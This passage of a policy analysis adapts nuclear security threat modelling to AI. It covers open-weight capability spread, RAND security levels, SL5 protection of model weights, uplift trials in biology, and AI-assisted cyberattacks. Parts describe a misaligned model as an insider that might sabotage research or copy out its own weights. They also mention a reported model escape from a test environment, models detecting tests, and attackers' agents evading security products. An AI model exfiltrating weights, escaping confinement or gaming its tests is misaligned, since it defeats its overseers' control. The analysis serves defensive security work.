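The cyber figures are the most relevant for an assessor worried about cyberattacks. Kimi's high general score is weak evidence about its hacking ability, particularly since Moonshot tried to reduce that ability. All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so open models may be further behind the best closed model than the estimates suggest. Still, a developer that withholds a dangerous ability should probably expect a downloadable model to have it within a year, and quite possibly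 within six months.

### Changing the model instead of guarding it

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers, on 23 October. Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the company had promised to release the full weights by 4 November. Once they were released, safeguards on Moonshot's servers would not restrain anyone who had downloaded the model, so any lasting precaution had to be in the model itself.

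The Next Web described one such precaution in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement. This is probably because breaking into software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and a company that sells a programming model does not want to remove those skills.

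Nuclear operators sometimes do something similar. Many research reactors have switched from highly enriched uranium to fuel that would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, so thieves have less to gain even if security is poor. To undo that change, they would need an enrichment plant. Someone with Kimi's weights can try to undo Moonshot's change by retraining the model on the missing material, and plenty of writing about cyberattacks is public. The removal is probably most effective against people who lack the skill or patience to retrain the model.

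A DBT is of little use to an assessor here because Kimi has no protection around it to evaluate. The remaining task is to find out how much hacking the model can still do, and how much more it could do after someone spends a few thousand dollars retraining it.

### Nuclear material outside regulatory control

Nuclear security has a version of this problem, because radioactive material sometimes goes missing. The IAEA's guidance on DBTs covers only material under regulatory control. States have a separate IAEA guide for all other material, *Risk Informed Approach for Nuclear Security Measures* (2015). Material is out of regulatory control when it is present somewhere without proper authorization, because controls failed or never existed. Examples include a source stolen from a hospital and one that a bankrupt factory left in a shed, whether or not anyone has reported them.

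Lost material has no site to defend, so the IAEA starts with the people who might use it. Officials consider who these people are, what material they could get, what device they could build and where they would take it. They then estimate risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Planners who use a DBT can often leave out the likelihood of an attack, but likelihood matters a great deal for lost material because the state must choose among many places to spend its money.

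One of the methods in the guide multiplies probabilities along a chain of steps. Here is an example with invented figures. In a given year there is a 10 per cent chance that some group tries to scatter radioactive material in a city. If it tries, it has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining the material, then a 50 per cent chance of building a device that works, and then a 60 per cent chance of reaching the target undetected:

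0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.006

That is six chances in a thousand. Detectors at the ports might halve the risk by bringing the last figure down to 30 per cent. A campaign to collect forgotten sources might also halve it, by bringing the chance of obtaining material down to 10 per cent. Officials can then compare what the two measures cost. The IAEA warns them not to make such comparisons look more reliable than they are, because there have been few real cases to base estimates on.

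This is a better starting point for a released model than a DBT is. The IAEA points out that a group's chance of getting material depends on what is available anywhere in the world, and that attackers are likely to go to the most vulnerable site. Better security at one site may just send them to another. For AI models this can be put simply. Let n models be capable enough for some attack, and let hᵢ be the chance that the attacker gets the necessary help from model i. An attacker who can choose freely among them succeeds in getting help with a probability of at least

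max(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

If two hosted models would help an attacker 1 per cent and 5 per cent of the time, and a downloaded one always would, the attacker is certain to get help. This would remain true even if the first developer cut its figure to 0.1 per cent. That reduction would matter only if the developer's model could do something the downloaded one couldn't. Otherwise, the remaining opportunities to stop the attack come later, for example in the supply of laboratory materials or in how fast Mozilla delivers its fixes.

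Unlike lost nuclear material, a model's weights can be copied. A missing kilogram of plutonium is in one place, or at most a few. Radiation detectors can help the police find it, and if they recover it, the thieves no longer have it. A copy of a model's weights emits no radiation, and seizing it leaves all the other copies in use. Between 1993 and the end of 2012, the IAEA's incident database received well over 2,000 reports of material out of regulatory control. Analysts know that this count is incomplete, but it gives them a minimum. People who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, by contrast, have no reason to report it.

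When plutonium goes missing, everyone responsible for it also wants it back. Z.ai, by contrast, published its weights on purpose, and most people who use them are presumably doing nothing wrong. A state that applied the IAEA's method to open-weight models would have to drop the aim of restoring control and keep the parts about detecting attacks and reducing the damage. A closed model with strict account checks is more like material under regulatory control, as long as no other developer has matched it.

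The IAEA doesn't completely rule out DBTs for lost material, and says a similar process may be useful for protecting a major public event. That fits the condition of custody, since a stadium hosting a final has gates, a guest list and an organiser who can hire more guards.

### The dispute over nuclear analogies

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Kahn and Horowitz argue that people who want to govern AI should stop borrowing from the nuclear field altogether. They criticize a proposal, supported by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, for an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA. They argue that AI has uses in almost every field, whereas the most politically important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. They also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old one changes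 its position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

Their other argument, about what they call excludability, bears most directly on facilities. Nuclear technology depends on plutonium or enriched uranium, which a small group of suppliers can withhold from everyone else. Kahn and Horowitz describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel. For AI, the nearest equivalent is advanced chips. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them into China, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs. Trained models are software, which people can copy without limit and companies want to sell widely.

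Events since June 2025 have mostly supported this. Kahn and Horowitz suggested that fast-following open models might prove good enough for most purposes, including illicit ones, and GLM-5.3 is now good enough to attack an up-to-date browser. Another part of their article is now less convincing. They were unsure whether AI's help to unskilled weapon makers was real or hypothetical, and they compared AI to a larger supply of physics PhDs, which can also make it easier for a country to get weapons of mass destruction but which nobody regulates like weapons. A physicist takes years to train, can refuse to help, and can work for only so many people at once. A downloaded model has none of these limits once somebody has removed its refusals. The Firefox experiment concerned hacking, not weapons of mass destruction, but it makes the comparison hard to accept as a general reason not to worry.

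People who borrow from nuclear security for narrower purposes can accept almost everything in the article. RAND's study of security in other industries was about protecting AI companies, which have sites to guard whatever their models are like. Assessors can describe a misuser's skills, money and time in categories close to the IAEA's even if AI has no counterpart to plutonium. Kahn and Horowitz object to a system that works by withholding an ingredient, and describing potential misusers doesn't involve withholding one. They aren't opposed to official standards either, and recommend the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as better models.

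They also accept that export controls can give a country a temporary lead, and say the question is then how to use it. Anthropic used its lead with Mythos Preview to find and report vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. A perimeter that holds for five months can be well worth having if defenders make use of that time.

Facility-based threat modeling goes wrong when a developer treats a test of its own service's defenses as a test of the capability. Suppose a company hires experts to play a plausible group of attackers and learns that they can't get hacking help out of its service. That is useful to know about the service. If an open-weight model with the same ability is later released, the result will still be correct, but the attackers can use that model instead.

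## Model weights and data centres, where the method fits

The weights of an unreleased model are much more like plutonium than a released model's capabilities are. The weights are files on particular computers in particular buildings, and a thief has to reach those computers or someone with access to them. They are also expensive to make and cheap to use. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent to generate about 750 words. A thief who gets the weights avoids the cost of training, much as a group with stolen plutonium doesn't need a reactor.

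For this part of AI, security specialists have already written something close to a design basis threat (DBT).

### Five attackers and five levels of security

RAND wanted companies and governments to mean the same thing when they called a model secure. It interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, among others, and sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity (OC), which is the skill and resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, use the same definitions:

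| Level | Comparable to | Time and budget | Advantages at the start | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
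| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an employee's access | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled staff |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Foreign intelligence agencies |
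| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber powers | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | The same state resources, plus access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND assigns the levels to operations rather than attackers because the same attacker can put in more or less effort. The leading states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. A developer therefore has to judge both which states have skilled hackers and how badly those states want its model.

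Each attacker level has a matching security level (SL). For example, a system at SL3 can likely stop OC3 attackers. RAND defines an SL5 system more cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build one.

To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. Experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for a single operation at each OC level against an average technology company. A defence against a method normally starts at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals and its own staff can leave out the defences against those eight.

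The requirements rise steeply from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL1 uses multifactor authentication and can rely on an ordinary cloud provider's data centres. At SL3 it sweeps its premises for hidden devices and has two independent layers of security. At SL5 it has eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the weights it needs to serve customers.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 varied widely. At one extreme was the view that the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, and at the other that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that met every SL5 requirement would therefore have less reason to be confident in its security than one that met every SL2 requirement and worried only about the attackers SL2 is meant to stop.

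The feasibility scores also concern one operation at a time, and RAND points out that many attempts are more likely to succeed than one. Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights each time it tries, and it tries twenty times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A foreign hacker who fails to steal model weights can usually try again soon, and needs to succeed only once because nobody can recall a copied file. Repeated attempts are less of a concern at a nuclear site, where raiders who fail tend to be killed or imprisoned.

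### A vault built for weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for the top level. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the large AI developers. The group wants those developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The stated adversary is RAND's OC5 attacker, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The draft's main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, whose models could rapidly improve their own successors. A rival state would have strong reasons to spend that much to steal such a model, or to stop the company from using it.

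Thiergart and colleagues seek to protect more than model weights. An attacker might steal research and software to help build a comparable model, tamper with training data, or collect the model's outputs for distillation. The aim is to keep all of these assets secret, intact and available, so the draft covers sabotage as well as theft.

Much of the physical design resembles that of a plutonium store. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection, and each enclave must be in a single building. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following them in, and at least two cleared people must be present at all times. The draft takes its alarm rules from American facilities for secret intelligence. Guards must respond within five minutes if protected material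 is in the open and within fifteen if it is in approved containers.

Because a leading model's weights are so large, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave delays a thief as a vault door would. This barrier has no close equivalent at a nuclear site. In a hypothetical example, two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes to copy at 1.25 gigabytes a second, but 23 days if the hardware allowed only one megabyte a second. The security team would have that long to notice the theft, even if the thief had a valid password and had got past everything else.

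Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly hamper legitimate work. The limits would certainly hamper some work. Under the SL5 draft, staff would have to carry any larger transfer between enclaves on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues concede might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

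The method works less well for what a developer's staff know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. Some of the most valuable are short enough to explain in casual conversation, which a data transfer limit of one megabyte a second would not prevent. The knowledge is also spread across laptops, documents, messages and people's heads rather than kept in one room. The experts at their workshop worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal something by accident. A thief would still need computers, data and engineers to use the insights, but a rival state may have all three.

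### When the model is the insider

Thiergart and colleagues add the model itself to the human insiders that a nuclear site has to consider. A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developer intended, might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out of the building. They call this "a distinct form of insider threat". Their draft has no measures specific to it, but they expect the defences against states to provide much of the protection. That is reasonable for the data limit, which slows a transfer no matter who starts it.

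The method is less convincing for measures that deal with staff. An operator checks a guard's employment history and criminal record before hiring, but a model has neither. The nearest substitute is to test how the model behaves, which is difficult if it can detect that it is being tested. Requiring two people for sensitive operations helps because two employees are unlikely to betray the operator together, but two copies of one model could easily share the same fault.

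The draft allows models to write and run their own research experiments, but only with few privileges and in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026, so a developer would be unwise to assume that confinement will hold.

### American guidance and the European security goal

Government bodies have started to write about the same problem in less detail. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July, divides a data centre's computing environment into four zones: computing, storage, access and management. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. Its recommendations include constant monitoring, repeated identity checks inside the network and human approval for critical actions. It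 also counts AI agents as insiders because they act autonomously.

Guo and Tomlinson describe threats ranging from tampered firmware to careless employees, but they don't sort attackers into levels. An engineer can learn from the draft that someone might corrupt a server's startup software, but not whether the proposed defence would hold against ten criminals or a thousand government experts. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres still lack established security standards.

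The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, these developers must specify "the threat actors their security mitigations are intended to protect against", including insiders. This statement is called the Security Goal in the Code, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate security measures depend on it. A developer that names foreign intelligence services would need stronger measures than one that names only criminals and its own staff.

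Under ASIS, developers must guard against insiders by checking the background of anyone who might get access to unreleased weights, training staff to recognise insider threats, looking for signs of tampering in training data, and isolating models to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out. Independent outsiders must also review the developers' security regularly. In a nuclear programme, by contrast, the state decides which attackers an operator has to stop.

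### How the attackers compare with a DBT

The table below maps RAND's attackers and the SL5 draft's adversary to the fields of the IAEA's model DBT, with some closely related fields combined.

| Field in the model DBT | RAND's five levels | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes, of weights | Yes, of weights, research, software and outputs |
| Sabotage | Outside the report's scope | Yes |
| Number | 1 to 1,000 | About 1,000 |
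| Funding | $1,000 to $1 billion | Up to $1 billion |
| Insider support | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates | Yes, kind not specified |
| Tactics | 38 methods | Six broad kinds of attack |
| Planning skills | Part of general expertise | Part of general expertise |
| Willing to kill; willing to die | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pathway | Networks, premises, staff, suppliers | Networks, premises, staff, suppliers |
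| Weapons; explosives | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tools; software tools; hardware tools | From no infrastructure to a state's | A state's infrastructure |
| Technical skills; computer expertise | From limited to years ahead of public knowledge | Years ahead of public knowledge |
| Contributing insider | For example, a senior researcher | Staff, or a misaligned model |
| Influence over suppliers | Yes, for some attackers | Yes |
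| Persistence | Several days to years | Years |

A developer could probably satisfy the European requirement with a short list of attackers and leave most of these fields blank.

The most obvious gap in RAND's attacker definitions is that they don't specify how many armed people would come or what weapons they would have, even though RAND's 38 attack methods include an armed break-in. A company could use the definitions to choose its network defences, but not to decide how many guards to hire or to calculate the guards' chance of winning a fight.

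RAND also puts every attacker on one scale, where each level includes the abilities of those below it, whereas the IAEA's form has separate columns for different kinds of attack. RAND groups ten professional hackers with a disgruntled researcher in OC3 because it judges that stopping either costs about the same. To account for the difference between them, it includes defences against both in SL3. This is sensible for a checklist, but anyone writing attack scenarios would have to separate the two again.

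RAND mostly lists measures and sets no attack scenarios that a company must defeat, so its scheme is closer to a representative threat statement than to a DBT. It doesn't offer the lists as a compliance standard, though, and at SL4 it wants companies to try to steal their own weights. Those attempts are the scheme's closest equivalent to a nuclear site's mock attacks.

SL5 also requires much more of a private company than a DBT does. At a nuclear site, a thousand experts backed by a major state would surely count as a beyond-design-basis threat, and the operator could leave most of the problem to the government. *AI Security Priorities* argues that only government has the authorities and capabilities that SL5 requires, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet its own staff well enough without official help. Their draft describes the attacker in detail, but no government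 has agreed to handle the attacks that the company can't stop.

### Permitted users

Unlike the operator of a plutonium store, an AI developer often sells the use of what it protects, in this case its model. A data centre that serves customers therefore needs what Guo and Tomlinson call an AI gateway, which receives requests from outside and returns answers.

Even if a developer secured its weights so well that no one could ever steal them, a paying customer could still use the model to design a cyberattack if the model would help with one. RAND's report accordingly covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and leaves aside misuse of a legitimate service as a separate problem. Both RAND and Thiergart and colleagues consider distillation as a way to copy a model, which a customer who wants one dangerous answer does not need to do.

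The blog article *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach that falls between theft and ordinary misuse. In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the day its restricted release began. Better access control might have kept the group out, but even perfect security for the weights would not have helped, because the group could use the model without taking them.

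The SL5 design partly avoids the problem by having no public customers. Its network supports training, research and internal use, so the only permitted users are employees and the company's own AI agents. A developer that wants to sell the model has to run it somewhere less isolated. RAND said in 2024 that more research would be needed to serve customers while meeting SL5.

### How measured capability sets the level of protection

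Capability assessment can determine how strongly a model's weights need to be protected. RAND's levels help a company work out which measures would stop which attackers, but not which attackers it needs to stop for a particular model. The SL5 draft uses capability thresholds for that. Its "covered models" are those that pass thresholds the developer has designated as requiring SL5 protection.

Nuclear regulators similarly require stricter protection for larger amounts of plutonium. They can weigh plutonium, but assessors have to estimate what a model can do, and may miss an ability that a different prompt or a little more training would bring out. If they underestimate a model, its developer may not protect it well enough. RAND suggests that developers could protect potentially risky models by default until they have assessed them.

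The purpose of the assessment also affects how to run it. An assessor who is choosing a security level should measure what the model can do without refusals or filters, since neither would restrain someone who stole the weights. An assessor who is deciding whether to open the service to the public needs to know how well the refusals and filters work. An assessor could reasonably approve a model for public use and still find that it needs very strong protection against theft.

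Developers can't wait for test results before they start building security measures, because a shielded building or a new security feature in a chip takes years, while a new model may pass a threshold within months of the last one. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants companies to prepare early enough to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. On its web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group says that on the present path AI will likely reach the thresholds for automated research before any developer reaches SL5.

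## Attackers whose abilities change with the model

The engineers who time how long the plutonium store's vault would hold can treat the abilities of its six attackers as fixed, because the vault's presence doesn't make anyone better with a drill. A design basis threat (DBT) relies on the site having no effect on what attackers can do.

In an AI capability assessment, part of the attacker's skill comes from the model under test. Suppose an assessor assumes the attacker is a chemistry graduate with $10,000 and six months to spare. Once the graduate has the model, this description is incomplete because it leaves out the advice the model can provide at any hour. The assessor can't specify in advance how good that advice is, because the test is meant to measure it.

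A DBT treats the threat and the facility as separate inputs. For a model M, the chance that an actor a causes a given harm, p(a, M), depends on the actor and the model together. Uplift compares this with p(a, 0), the same actor's chance without the model. An assessor can describe the actor in advance, but the relevant attacker is that actor using the model.

### Distance to harm

CSIS pictures the problem as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, such as a criminal group that wants to break into a hospital's computers. A high gate means the harm is hard to bring about, regardless of how much damage it would do. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach the gate, including expertise, money, staff, materials and access. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI adds others, for example by writing code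 or explaining why an experiment failed. The remaining gap between the ladder and the gate is the actor's distance to harm.

A model that can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure is of little use to a novice without a laboratory, but it might supply the only thing that a technician who works in one still lacks. CSIS makes a similar point about propaganda, which a model can write in bulk but which achieves little without an audience that trusts the source. CSIS therefore wants evaluations to specify the harm, the actor and what the actor already has. It also wants them to report which bottleneck the model eases, how that changes the speed, scale, reliability or secrecy of an attack, and which obstacles remain. CSIS also asks whether the same ability would help defenders.

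The picture is useful because it includes the actor's starting point in the measurement. It is less useful for showing small chances, because a gate in it is either within reach or not, while a real attacker's chance of success can rise a hundredfold and still be tiny. It also shows only one actor at a time, so it leaves out how many others are at the same height.

### Many weak attackers and a few strong ones

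Suppose three groups of people try to cause the same harm, and a new model helps only the least skilled group. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Group | People | Chance of success before | Expected successes before | Chance of success after | Expected successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Skilled | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Unskilled | 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10 |
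| Total | 101,010 | | 2.1 | | 12 |

Before the model is available, the unskilled group contributes almost none of the expected successes. Afterwards it accounts for ten of the twelve, even though each member has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding.

An assessor who used one attacker to represent everybody could easily miss this. If that attacker is an expert, the strongest in the table, the chance of success is 0.1 with or without the model, and the assessor reports no uplift. If the attacker is typical, and therefore unskilled, they almost always fail. Averaging over all 101,010 people does show an increase, from about 1 in 48,000 to about 1 in 8,400, but it doesn't show who became more dangerous. That matters because a safeguard that defeats a novice may not slow an expert at all.

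Nuclear operators mostly avoid this problem because a site that can stop six trained raiders can usually stop two untrained ones who use the same route. It therefore makes sense to design for the strongest attackers in the DBT. This approach doesn't work for uplift, because evaluators who show that a model adds nothing to an expert's chances still know very little about what it adds to a novice's.

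A trial couldn't directly measure the change shown in the table either. If 77 unskilled people attempted the whole attack with the model, the chance of seeing even one success would be less than 1 per cent, so assessors have to measure easier steps and infer the rest.

The expected number also doesn't show how the successes might be distributed. If the attempts are independent, at least one unskilled person is almost certain to succeed with the model. But people who use the same model may get the same advice. Suppose the advice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sound, and anyone who follows sound advice has a 10 per cent chance of success. Each person's chance is still 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, and the expected number of unskilled successes is still ten. Yet 999 times out of 1,000 nobody succeeds, and the other time about 10,000 people do. A government would prepare very differently for these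 two situations. Real attempts probably fall somewhere in between. Users share a model's mistakes, and a single trick for getting past its refusals can spread to all of them, but their laboratories and patience differ.

Motive matters even more. The table counts only people who try. If it counted everyone who could try, each group would need another factor:

E = Σ nᵢ qᵢ pᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of people in group i, qᵢ the fraction who make an attempt, and pᵢ their chance of success. Suppose that everyone in the first two groups tries, but only one unskilled person in 1,000 does. The model then raises the expected total from 2.0001 to 2.01, which nobody would notice. Whether the hundredfold uplift is alarming or trivial depends on q, and q is probably the figure that assessors know least about. It may not stay fixed either, since people who now think an attack is hopeless might try if they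 heard that a model made it easier.

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a future laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The predicted increase in risk may be smaller than the uplift partly because few people want to cause an outbreak. Laboratory skill is also only one of several things an attacker needs.

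### What trials with novices have found

Novices have gained most from AI on tasks they can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments questions from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from 2025. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

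On three of the four task sets with expert scores for comparison, novices with AI also beat the experts, who worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Safeguards made little difference, as 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Often, though, the models alone scored higher than the novices using them, so these novices had better answers available than the ones they submitted.

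The 4.7-fold odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol come from a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. It also describes laboratory checks of selected AI-written protocols, which make the scoring more credible than a written exercise alone would. But a person with a workable protocol still has to carry it out.

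*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of that step, the trial that CSIS cites as a null result. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI. For eight weeks they came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Three of their five tasks modelled the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions. The models ran without the public versions' safety filters, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

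Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). No individual task showed a significant difference in the full group. Growing cells came closest, with 68.8 per cent succeeding with AI and 55.3 per cent without. The difference on that task was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could slightly hinder people or substantially help them.

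The null result is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. AI users still made more progress on the intermediate steps. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it, and AI users who mastered cell culture did so about six days sooner than those without AI.

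In the trial, the AI group asked for materials sooner but asked for the right ones no more often, because models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. AISI, by contrast, has reported that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used AI more were more likely to succeed. However, AISI gives no figures for a comparison group, and more motivated participants may both use a model more and work harder.

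Written test results would have suggested a much larger effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find.

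Smaller studies have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of any. A 2025 pilot with ten people favoured AI but was too small to be conclusive. The paper also lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own trials. Zhang and colleagues note that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter protection.

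None of these ratios is close to the hundredfold increase in the invented table. Such an increase isn't absurd, though, because gains at separate steps can multiply. If each of five independent steps became 2.5 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would become about 98 times as likely to succeed (2.5⁵). The laboratory trial showed no sign of this by mid-2025. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for completing the core sequence was 1.32, slightly lower than their estimate for a single typical task.

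An actor's starting point now includes other AI models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether the developer's new open model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. Experts marked the plans on 14 points, and nobody tested them in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the small study's results aren't statistically significant. Because attackers can already use Kimi K3, it is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to release Beam. But the comparison can't show how much either model helps a novice beyond what the internet provides, so a developer that reports "no uplift over Kimi" is answering a different question from Hong and colleagues.

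### The user's skill affects how much a model adds

The evidence suggests that how much skill a model adds depends on the user. If so, an assessor cannot measure that amount once and add it to every actor. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their novices gained so little. They found no sign that prior biology experience made a difference within their trial, but none of the participants had much.

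Anthropic reported some support for this in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document released with the model. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. The model sometimes made errors of scale or presented guesses as figures. People who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while others tended to carry them forward.

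In a separate exercise with a beneficial aim, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without it, so that opinion wasn't tested, and five teams is a very small sample. Still, the exercise suggests that a model can more easily help a biologist do passable work in an unfamiliar specialty than help a novice do the work of a biologist.

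If so, the skilled group, in the middle row of the invented table, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Raising that group's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.01 would add nine expected successes, nearly as many as the hundredfold increase adds for the unskilled group. Hong and colleagues' trial, the largest conducted in a laboratory, included no one from the skilled group.

### Hackers with an AI model

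Outsiders can learn more about real attackers from hacking than from biology, because hackers attack often and leave traces. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025, in *Fortune*). It suspected a state was behind the attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By August, it had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated.

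The strongest of them was an espionage operation that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its tools and automatically rebuilt any that had been detected. The group would have been dangerous without AI, which mainly let it work faster and made new detection methods less of a setback.

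Much weaker attackers also did serious damage. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist broke into at least four websites and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The attacks ran for a month on AI access the activist had stolen from paying customers. Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to the ShinyHunters extortion collective went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

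A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations and found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so "weak" describes the group's resources better than its skill.

Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. This is a problem for schemes that tie an attacker's skill to the size of the organisation, as RAND's attacker levels do. The number of attackers is also harder to interpret. It limits what a group can do when raiding a vault, but one hacker can run many AI agents at once and leave them working overnight.

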